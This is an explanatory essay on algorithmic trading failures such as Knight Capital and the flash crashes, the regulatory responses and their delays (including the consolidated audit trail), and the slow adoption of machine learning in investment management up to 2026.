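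The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The setting now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 automated emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

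When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders to the market after each customer's order had been filled. If a customer wanted 400 shares, the server could buy 400, then another 400, and continue until someone stopped it. Staff saw a huge position building up but could not tell where it came from. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

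In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The risk-monitoring software relied on people to watch it and did not display the limits.

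Knight's final loss was more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the accident. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year Knight had merged with Getco.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

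### Later accidents

On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, again without obvious news. Banks that made markets in the bonds pulled back, while high-frequency firms kept trading but offered smaller quantities. This was one of the largest and most heavily traded markets in the world, so high volume in normal times did not guarantee protection against a flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events might be part of a "new normal".

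The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016, early in the Asian trading day, when few of the people who normally traded it were at work. CME paused trading in its sterling futures, as it had paused the E-mini in 2010, but this time the pause may have made things worse. Some firms used the futures price to set their own prices for the pound, and they withdrew from the market when that price disappeared.

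In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which worked correctly and sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at the Aurora data centre, not a fault in trading software, stopped CME's futures markets for about ten hours. Customers could not easily move their futures orders to another exchange.

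### Which failures a firm could have prevented

| Failure | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty deployment | Knight, 2012 | a second person checking the servers |
| Mistaken order | Citigroup, 2022 | a firm limit on the size of an order |
| Interaction among programs that each worked as intended | E-mini futures, 2010 | a sell algorithm that slowed down as prices fell |
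| Withdrawal of market makers | individual shares in 2010, US government bonds in 2014, sterling in 2016 | market makers with more capital and a reason to stay |
| Equipment failure | CME, 2025 | a quick switch to a backup site |

Knight could have found its mistake by examining its own computers, but Waddell & Reed could not have tested its algorithm this way because the result depended on other firms' secret programs. Waddell & Reed could still have set the algorithm to stop below a certain price.

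Market makers had abandoned falling markets before trading was automated, as some Nasdaq dealers did in October 1987. Automation sped up the withdrawal so much that prices could collapse and recover before most investors noticed.

### Whether competition caused them

Competition may have hurried Knight. The SEC approved the New York exchange's programme on 3 July 2012 and the programme opened on 1 August, so a firm that was not ready risked losing orders to rivals from the first day. But the SEC did not attribute the failure to haste in its order. Power Peg had been unused for nine years, and checking eight servers would have taken almost no effort.

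The link is stronger in the Flash Crash. Kirilenko and colleagues discuss a theory in which market makers choose to hold too little capital for a rare wave of selling, because staying ready for one costs money every day. A firm that held more capital would earn less than its competitors in normal times. The E-mini market also had no rule requiring anyone to keep buying.

In the arms races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, other people usually suffer the consequences of a firm's carelessness. Knight, however, bore the losses from its own carelessness and lost its independence. The risk of such an outcome should have been a strong reason to be careful, but it was not enough. This counts against assuming that firms will use AI safely whenever their own money is at stake.

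### Who paid, and whether accidents became rarer

Other traders gained much of what Knight lost, because they sold to it at inflated prices or bought from it cheaply. Knight's trading also distorted share prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of all trading during the accident, and prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors trading at the time got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones.

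Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the large seller in the Flash Crash lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at bad prices, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its order. Private investors' losses depended partly on luck, because exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Someone whose $40 share sold for one cent got it back, but someone who sold at $20 lost half the share's value.

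These losses were small compared with the amount of trading. Spread over a year of American share trading, roughly $50 trillion, Knight's loss comes to about nine cents per $10,000 traded. Adding the highest estimate of the fund's loss raises that to 14 cents. At the rate Aquilina and colleagues found in London, sniping would cost about 42 cents, so the everyday speed race may well have cost more than the two most famous accidents combined. This comparison excludes other investors' losses on 6 May and any harm to their confidence in the market.

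It is much harder to say whether accidents became less frequent. That depends on how far and how fast a price must move to count as an accident, and older records are too coarse to show falls that lasted only seconds. None of the later accidents described here cost a single firm as much as Knight's, and regulators had by then required more safeguards. But sudden crashes continued in bonds and currencies after 2010, so there is better evidence that firms learned to limit their own mistakes than that markets became less prone to crashes.

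## How regulators responded, and how long it took

Within six weeks of the Flash Crash of May 2010, American exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too fast. That May, the SEC also proposed a single record of every order in American shares and options, so that investigators could reconstruct such a crash quickly. The exchanges did not finish building it until July 2024.

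The other measures that regulators completed took between 18 months and just over six years. Each delay in the table runs from the formal proposal to the date when exchanges or firms first had to comply, except the audit trail's, which runs to the trail's completion. The single-share pauses and price bands applied first to large companies' shares and later to others.

| Measure | Problem | Proposed | Adopted | In effect | Delay |
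|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-share pauses | sudden collapses in individual shares | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | about 1 month |
| Market access rule | unchecked orders reaching exchanges | January 2010 | November 2010 | July 2011 | 18 months |
| Lower triggers for market-wide halts | old triggers too high for the 2010 crash | September 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | 18 months |
| Price bands | pauses that came only after a bad trade | April 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | 2 years |
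| Regulation SCI | failures of exchanges' own systems | March 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | 2 years 8 months |
| MiFID II | poorly controlled algorithms in Europe | October 2011 | May 2014 | January 2018 | 6 years 2 months |
| Regulation AT | poorly controlled algorithms in American futures | November 2015 | never | never | abandoned June 2020 |
| Consolidated audit trail | no single record of orders | May 2010 | July 2012 (rule), November 2016 (plan) | July 2024 | 14 years |

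### Fixes within weeks

The single-share pause stopped trading in a share on every exchange when its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told the Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the SEC had published the rules for comment less than two weeks after the crash. The rules covered the S&P 500 companies first and the thousand largest companies from September.

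The New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in a share when its price moved too far, but other exchanges kept trading the same share. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. A pause on all exchanges would probably have stopped the fall much sooner.

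In September the SEC also approved fixed rules for cancelling mistaken trades. Exchanges had chosen the 60% cut-off for the 6 May trades only afterwards, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand. In November it approved a ban on stub quotes, such as the one-cent bids at which Accenture's shares had traded.

The pauses had a weakness, because they took effect only after a share had traded at a bad price. Price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", prevent such trades. If a large company's share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%, exchanges will refuse any trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

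### Whether the Flash Crash led to circuit breakers

Some circuit breakers predate the Flash Crash, although the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites circuit breakers as curbs that followed it. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, in response to the crash of October 1987, and CME's five-second pause in the E-mini was also in place before 6 May. Single-share pauses did follow the Flash Crash.

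The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading that day. They required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the index fell by just over 9% at its worst. Even a 10% fall at that point would not have halted trading, because that trigger stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

Exchanges later lowered the first trigger to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and applied it until 3:25 p.m. The index was more than 8% below the previous day's close at its lowest point on 6 May, so the new rule would have halted trading for 15 minutes. After the crash, regulators extended and repaired an idea that was already more than 20 years old, which may be one reason they could act so quickly.

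### Automatic checks on orders

The SEC proposed the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010, before the Flash Crash. Some brokers had been letting trading firms use the brokers' exchange memberships to send orders straight to the matching engine. Checking each order took time, so firms competing over microseconds had a reason to look for brokers who skipped the checks. The rule requires brokers to automatically reject orders that exceed a set credit or capital limit or look like mistakes, whether the orders are their own or their customers'.

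The rule had applied for more than a year when Knight Capital had its accident in August 2012. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced its first enforcement action under the rule, in which Knight would pay $12 million. Exchanges had brought disciplinary cases earlier, and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* cites two, from 2011 and 2012.

A regulator reading Knight's written policies could easily have missed that the firm's position limit wasn't connected to its trading. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost Knight, so it gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The penalty was probably most useful for showing other brokers what the SEC expected of them.

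### Exchanges, futures and Europe

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires exchanges and some other important trading systems to test their software, maintain backup sites and report serious failures to the SEC. It does not generally cover brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's order-routing software. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal two years later.

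The CFTC proposed comparable rules for futures trading, called Regulation AT, which would have required many automated trading firms to register, test their programs and put limits on their orders. The most disputed provision would have let the CFTC inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regard that code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it instead adopted three general principles, which require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions but let them choose how.

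The European Union went furthest with MiFID II, the successor to the 2007 directive, which requires high-frequency firms to obtain authorisation. Any firm that trades by algorithm must test its programs and be able to cancel all its orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, and must limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it completes. Germany had introduced some of these requirements in 2013. The EU postponed its rules from January 2017 to January 2018 because regulators and firms had not finished the data systems they needed.

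### Why investigators could not replay 6 May

The CFTC assembled the complete E-mini order book within a few weeks because a single exchange held all of it. Berman explains that the book revealed a decline traders could not have seen on their screens. Bids close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, but total bids had already fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m.

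The SEC needed three months and a dedicated team to collect similar data for shares. Each exchange used its own formats and conventions, and investigators found it hard even to match a trade with the prices on offer at the time. Exchange staff warned that investigators could not reconstruct events to the millisecond, so the investigators generally worked minute by minute. Meanwhile, teams of 20 or more SEC staff held up to four interviews a day with trading firms.

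Regulators already had an audit trail of sorts. Nasdaq's operator had agreed to build one under a settlement with the SEC in 1996, and it later covered all listed shares. SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) lists its faults:

- It identified the broker that handled an order but not the customer. Someone who manipulated prices through several brokers would look like several unrelated traders.
- FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, rejected almost 425,000 faulty reports a day. It usually had to wait five business days before it could look for misconduct involving more than one firm.
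- The SEC had no direct access and could wait weeks for an exchange to answer a request.

Berman told his audience in October 2010 that with a consolidated audit trail he could have given his speech a few months earlier. He was probably right about shares, but the system the SEC later required covers only shares and options, so it would not have recorded the E-mini futures in which the crash began.

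Complete records do not guarantee that anyone will find the right pattern in them. After the arrest of Navinder Sarao in 2015, a senior executive at CME, the exchange where he had traded, said it had a full record of every message, order and trade, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times. The authorities still took nearly five years to arrest him. Michael Piwowar, an SEC commissioner, called for an inquiry into whether regulators had botched their analysis.

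### Fourteen years for one database

The SEC proposed the audit trail 20 days after the crash, so it had almost certainly been working on the idea already. It wanted brokers and exchanges to report every order in real time, with a single identifier that followed the order from start to finish. According to WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*, the SEC estimated that the industry would spend about $4 billion to set this up and $2.1 billion a year to run it.

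Only two of the 64 comment letters opposed the proposal outright, but many objected to its cost and to real-time reporting. In July 2012 the SEC adopted a weaker version. Firms could report by 8 a.m. the next trading day, and the database would link the records of each order afterwards. Small brokers would have three years to comply instead of two.

The 2012 rule only told the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for a database, and the SEC approved that plan in November 2016. The exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies to build the database and were supposed to start reporting their own data on 15 November 2017. Cherry Bekaert's *FINRA to Operate Consolidated Audit Trail System* reports that they missed the deadline after the SEC's chairman refused an extension. But the SEC's staff said they would not refer the delay for enforcement, so missing the deadline carried little penalty.

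On 1 February 2019 the exchanges confirmed they were replacing their contractor, most likely because of missed deadlines, A-Team Insight reported. Later that month CAT NMS, the exchanges' company for running the project, chose FINRA, which had lost the original competition. Brokers started reporting in stages in 2020.

The exchanges told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the system was complete. It was useful before then, since FINRA had judged it reliable enough to retire the old audit trail in September 2021. The delay up to that earlier date was just over 11 years.

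### Costs, privacy and lawsuits

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, blames the overruns on poor governance and funding arrangements in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

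Much of the increase came from the amount of data. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. If both figures count records in the same way, the cost per million records was about $1.61, below the $3.82 the SEC expected. Trading programs were producing more messages every year. The number of price quotes in U.S. options on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

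Governance also affected the cost of the consolidated audit trail, because the SEC and the exchanges found large savings once they looked for them. The trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes further cuts that the SEC approved in March, including shorter data retention.

The original plan also required the database to hold investors' personal details, which critics feared would invite hackers and government surveillance. The head of the American Securities Association called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and for American investors' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these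 exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete details already collected.

To get a customer's name, investigators therefore still have to ask brokers through an electronic request system from the late 1980s. The database uses codes to link one customer's orders at different brokers, so investigators can still use it to find patterns that the old audit trail didn't show.

The exchanges and brokers also fought over who would pay for the database. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs, in a case brought by the American Securities Association. The SEC issued a new order on 16 March 2026, and by 24 March opponents had challenged it in the same court. A separate lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February the House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised the possibility of more limited surveillance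 or improvements to older systems.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database, pay for it with money from Congress and repeal the 2012 rule. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA had all supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. Atkins had said in a letter that August that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

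Even then, the record will be too coarse for the fastest trading. The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. In the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied, the median gap between winner and loser was 46 microseconds, less than a thousandth of that, so brokers' timestamps could not show which of two firms acted first. MiFID II requires high-frequency firms in Europe to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds.

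### Why some measures took weeks and others years

The quick fixes changed rules inside the exchanges' own computers. Each exchange had to agree on a limit with about a dozen others and program it, while brokers could mostly carry on as before. The exchanges also lost little trading, because the pauses lasted only a few minutes and had halted only about a dozen stocks by October 2010. The SEC approved the pauses as a pilot, so it could correct mistakes later.

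The audit trail required every broker that handled orders to file new reports, in formats that let a computer follow an order from one firm to the next. Competing exchanges also had to design and pay for the system together, although regulators would get most of the benefit and no exchange would gain customers by finishing early. Trading firms had built microwave networks within months because a faster link earned them money, but nobody had a similar reason to hurry the audit trail.

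The size of the task does not explain all of the delay. More than four years passed between the 2012 rule and the approval of the plan, and no one had started building the system by then. Regulation AT was a much smaller project, but it failed because it threatened trading firms' secrets. Regulators generally moved fastest when a measure did not threaten the industry's income or secrets.

### Whether the rules worked

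Price bands have the clearest evidence of effect, because while they apply, an exchange cannot execute a trade in a $40 share at one cent. But they can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Arbitrage between a fund and the shares it holds became difficult when some of them could not trade.

The market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time. But nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. The prospect of a halt may even speed up selling if investors rush to trade before it starts.

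Evidence for the other measures is thinner. The market access rule was already in force when Knight had its accident, so it did not prevent the costliest failure of the kind it was meant to stop. Later accidents cost individual firms less, but other firms may have learned more from Knight's near-bankruptcy than from the rule. In 2022, four years after MiFID II took effect, Citigroup's controls blocked much of its trader's mistaken order but still let through enough to disrupt Sweden's market. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in many shares because of an error involving its backup systems, the kind of failure that Regulation SCI was meant to prevent.

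The market's survival and continued low trading costs are weak evidence for this approach to regulation, though its supporters can cite both. Prices also recovered within about 20 minutes on 6 May 2010, before any of these measures existed, and most of the fall in trading costs had come before that day.

Critics can argue that regulators acted after high-frequency trading was entrenched. High-frequency firms took part in at least half of American share trading by 2009, and the SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010. By then the SEC did not intend to reverse automation. Schapiro told the Senate that nobody should try to return to trading crowds on exchange floors.

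Adopting price bands late did little harm, because they work as well in an automated market as they would have in a half-automated one. The delay mattered more for the speed race. By the time economists had explained why the race was wasteful, exchanges were earning large sums from colocation and fast data, and none of the measures in the table removed the reward for arriving first.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers the response to the Flash Crash as a good example of how to regulate AI when new dangerous uses appear. The quick part of that response depended on unusual advantages, since a few exchanges could stop trading within seconds and cancel the worst trades afterwards. A hospital or court that relied on a faulty AI system could not undo the harm so easily, and a response that took six weeks might come too late for the people affected.

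## Machine learning in investment management, 2010 to 2026

By 2010 computer programs were making markets and executing large orders, but people still chose most investments. Machine learning software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Funds that let it choose their investments remained rare after 2010, although it seemed well suited to the job. Funds calculate their returns every day, have decades of prices to learn from, and can make a great deal of money from a slightly better forecast.

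### How many funds let a model decide

ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) gives the most careful count. The regulator searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 European funds and found 145 funds that said they used AI or machine learning to invest. The number on the market rose from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. These funds managed just over €13 billion, equivalent to about 0.1% of the money in the EU's standard type of public fund. AI seemed to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145 funds, and that subset held roughly €650 million, or 5% of the group's money.

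ESMA will have missed managers who use AI for research without mentioning it to investors. Its data also include few hedge funds, the lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, which are probably the heaviest users. A looser search overcounts users. In a first pass, before closer checks, Wong (2025) screened the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds for terms connected with AI, and 19% contained at least one.

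Surveys of firms produce much higher figures because they count any use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of responding firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the 2026 survey's figure as 86%. Respondents included banks and insurers, and differed between surveys. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports the results of a similar survey from 2025.

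| Survey | Firms using AI | AI that acts with little human control |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 75% | 2% of uses |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 86% | 2% of firms |
| ESMA, 2025 | 55%, including trials | 5% of uses |

A firm can use AI to summarise company reports, time the pieces of a large order or look for misconduct while a person still decides what to own. Most of the 836 uses in ESMA's survey were supporting tasks such as drafting, processing data and writing code. Only 19 involved optimising a portfolio, 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 were in high-frequency trading. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In Britain, no more than 9% of firms used them, or planned to, for sensitive actions such as executing trades.

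ESMA's survey probably understates trading firms' use of AI, because more than 40% of its respondents were in Portugal and Malta. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, supervises several large trading firms. Its *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that about half of 323 institutions used AI or intended to within a year. The figure reached 75% among the leading groups, which were large managers and proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The proprietary traders also used AI to forecast prices.

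### What the AI funds earned

ESMA compared the funds' alphas, which measure return after costs relative to a benchmark with similar risk. The figures are quarterly averages for the three years to June 2024.

| Type of fund | AI funds | Other funds | 95% range for the difference (percentage points) | AI funds measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | −0.37% | −0.35% | −0.23 to +0.19 | 35 |
| Bonds | −0.07% | −0.14% | −0.15 to +0.29 | 7 |
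| Mixed | −0.17% | −0.12% | −0.21 to +0.11 | 23 |
| Alternative assets | −0.16% | −0.09% | −0.38 to +0.23 | 10 |

Every range includes zero, so ESMA found no significant difference. But the ranges are wide enough that the AI equity funds' true performance could have been as much as 0.8 percentage points a year better, which investors would value highly, or 0.9 points worse. Equity funds of both kinds trailed their benchmarks by about 1.4% a year.

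Earlier American studies that ESMA cites also found no advantage over the market. Chen and Ren (2022) found that AI-powered funds beat funds run by people but not the market, while Praxmarer and Simon (2024) found that the two kinds of fund performed about equally well.

These results are weak evidence of how well the best models perform, because a firm with a very profitable model might prefer to invest its own money with it rather than sell it to the public for a fee of 1% or 2% a year.

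### Why daily returns are not enough

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. This is the strategy's average annual return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return, which measures how widely the return varies. A fund that beats cash by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which many investors would be happy with.

Chance could also produce such a result. After T years, the uncertainty in the fund's average return is 10% divided by √T. By the usual statistical standard, the average has to be at least 1.96 times its uncertainty before anyone can tell it from zero. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5:

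- 0.5 × √T = 1.96
- T = (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² = 15.4 years

After 15.4 years, a fund whose true ratio is 0.5 still has only a 50% chance of passing the test. It would need 31 years to have an 80% chance.

Measuring returns daily does not shorten the wait. With 252 trading days in a year, the daily ratio is 0.5 ÷ √252, or about 0.03, so the test takes about 3,900 days, which is still 15.4 years. Daily figures quickly show how much a fund's returns vary, but they barely improve the estimate of the average return.

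A market maker learns much faster than a fund manager because it makes many more separate bets. Suppose the average profit on a decision is 2% of the standard deviation of that profit. Telling such a small edge from luck takes about 10,000 independent decisions, since 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 standard errors. A market-making program might make that many trades in a day, while a fund manager who makes 100 independent decisions a year would need a century.

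Profit is therefore a reliable measure of performance for a market maker but not for most fund managers, although both can check their profits every evening. This probably explains much of the delay in automating investment choices, because a firm could not easily tell whether its model was better than the person it would replace.

### Large gains on paper

The best-known evidence that machine learning can choose shares well is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. They used data on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016, with more than 900 predictors, such as a share's recent returns and the company's size. They trained several kinds of model on the earlier data and tested them on the last 30 years.

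The best neural network explained only 0.40% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns. If forecasts and returns both followed bell curves centred on zero, a forecast that weak would get the direction right about 52% of the time. The forecasts were still valuable when applied to thousands of shares. A strategy that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs, more than twice that of a leading strategy based on ordinary regression. An investor would need about two years of returns to distinguish that ratio from zero.

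The same study illustrates overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in past data that will not recur. An ordinary regression using all the predictors was less accurate at forecasting returns than guessing zero every month. The more successful methods limited how closely a model could fit its training data.

Researchers can also overfit by testing many strategies, which computers have made easy, and keeping the best. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 unrelated strategies on ten years of data and none has any real value. The best will still show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 on average, and someone who saw only that result might invest in it.

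The data also contain fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Sixty years contain only 720 months, and shares tend to rise and fall together. If every pair among 3,000 equally volatile shares has a correlation of 0.25, their average return is about as uncertain as the average of four uncorrelated shares. Betting on differences between shares removes some of this common movement. That may be why Gu and colleagues gained less from forecasting the whole market, where the neural network raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.77.

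### What survives costs and competition

Trading costs can eliminate the profit from a good forecast. Suppose a strategy earns 6% a year above cash with a standard deviation of 12%, which gives it a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If it replaces its whole portfolio every month and each replacement costs 0.4%, trading costs 4.8% a year and leaves a return of 1.2%. The Sharpe ratio falls to 0.1, and it would take 384 years of returns to distinguish that from zero.

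In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023), Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found that much of the profit from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, came from very small or financially distressed companies and from volatile periods, when trading is difficult. Reasonable trading costs reduced the profit further, though the signals kept some value in recent years. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (2022), by Theis Jensen and colleagues, found that models trained without regard to costs relied too much on short-lived signals in small companies, and that a model that included costs from the start did better. The large gains of 2020 therefore seem to have been partly real, but an investor could have collected much less than the headline figure.

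Profits also shrink when others copy a strategy. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. After publication they were 58% lower, and the additional fall probably came largely from investors who had read the research.

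Markets also change for other reasons. Bagattini (2024), an economist at ESMA, lists sudden breaks in the data and shifts in market conditions among the obstacles to strategies run entirely by AI. A model trained on American share prices from 2000 to 2015 would have used data spanning the move to decimal prices, Regulation NMS and a financial crisis. Image classifiers have an easier task because the objects they identify do not change in response to the software.

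### Clients, risk managers and careers

A fund manager also has to keep clients long enough to show that a good model works. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and returns that follow a bell curve has a 31% chance of doing worse than cash in any one year and a 19% chance over three years. If clients leave a fund that does worse than cash over three years, about one in five funds with a model this good will lose them. A manager who picked the shares himself can explain his reasoning, while one who relied on a neural network may look careless. Managers therefore have a personal reason to treat the model's output as advice and make the final decision themselves.

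Client demand for AI funds was weak. In the three years to early 2024, investors mostly took more money out of the AI funds ESMA counted than they put in. According to Investment Officer, an earlier ESMA study found that the risk to their reputations could make firms very cautious about promoting AI.

Firms also have to satisfy regulators and their own risk departments. The AFM expects asset managers to tell clients how far AI determines their investments. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely because outside suppliers had built it. The Bank's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) says cautious risk teams and traditional methods of checking models were slowing deployment.

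### Trading firms buy AI chips

Firms that trade over short periods face fewer of these obstacles. They mostly risk their own money, and they can test a forecast thousands of times a day. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments and trades on those forecasts. It has about 300 employees, trades $250 billion a day and owns more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models.

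LeapRate's *XTX Markets Opens Finland Data Centre* (2026) reported that XTX Markets opened a data centre in Kajaani, Finland, in November 2026. The centre is the first of five the firm plans there, and XTX says its deep learning models need the computing power. XTX has also complained that slow permits put the electricity supply for the later buildings in doubt.

Jane Street has made the largest known commitments. In April 2026 it agreed to spend about $6 billion on computing from CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, and bought $1 billion of its shares. Jane Street said it was training "large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data". A contract with another provider, Crusoe, is worth about $13 billion over five years, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). Together, the two contracts are worth about 38 times what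 Laughlin and colleagues estimated that Spread's cable and the early microwave networks cost.

Jane Street can afford large amounts of computing power. It earned a record $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*. The firm ran tens of thousands of GPUs and expected to have hundreds of thousands soon. It holds some positions for hours or weeks and has been moving towards longer holding periods, where forecasts are harder to test but speed matters less.

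Its competitors are spending heavily too. Hudson River Trading signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement with CoreWeave in August, according to Faridi (2026) in *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure*. McMurray reported in October, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, that Citadel Securities has greatly increased its use of Google's AI chips. Optiver's chief executive expects to spend billions and described an investment cycle of more than ten years, according to Butcher in *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds*.

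This spending is good evidence that firms expect machine learning to be profitable, but weaker evidence that it already is. None of these firms publishes its models' earnings separately from those of the rest of its trading. Hudson River Trading's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was no higher than a year earlier, despite the extra spending. Some firms may also be buying chips mainly because their rivals are, as they once bought faster links.

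The cost is already affecting investment funds. Butcher reports that the hedge fund firm D.E. Shaw is adding a technology charge of 0.12% a year to one fund's fees. Bobby Jain, who founded another hedge fund firm, decided to return outside investors' money and work only for the much larger Millennium, partly to use its computing power.

### Language models as research assistants

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have spread through investment firms since 2023, mostly as assistants. In ESMA's 2025 survey, 44% of AI uses relied on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. But when ESMA searched fund documents earlier, it found only one fund that said it used generative AI to help choose shares. According to McMurray, trading firms also use language models to extract information from untidy sources that ordinary trading models can't easily use.

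JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This seems to conflict with XTX's account of its business, but "AI" probably means different things in the two accounts. The report was about AI agents, while XTX uses specialised models that forecast prices. A bank may let a program trade within fixed limits and still refuse to let a general-purpose agent decide what to buy.

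Language models are also unusually hard to test on past data. A model trained on text from 2025 may have learned which companies prospered in 2020, so a test that has it pick shares using news from 2020 is partly a test of memory. A fair test can use only events after the model's training ended, which usually means a year or two of data, and the firm will probably have replaced the model by the time that much has accumulated.

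### When many firms use similar models

Widespread use of AI might also destroy the profits that firms are seeking. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which funds train similar software on similar data and find the same patterns. Their trades remove those patterns and change the data that the next models learn from. The funds respond by spending more on AI, which speeds up the loss of profits.

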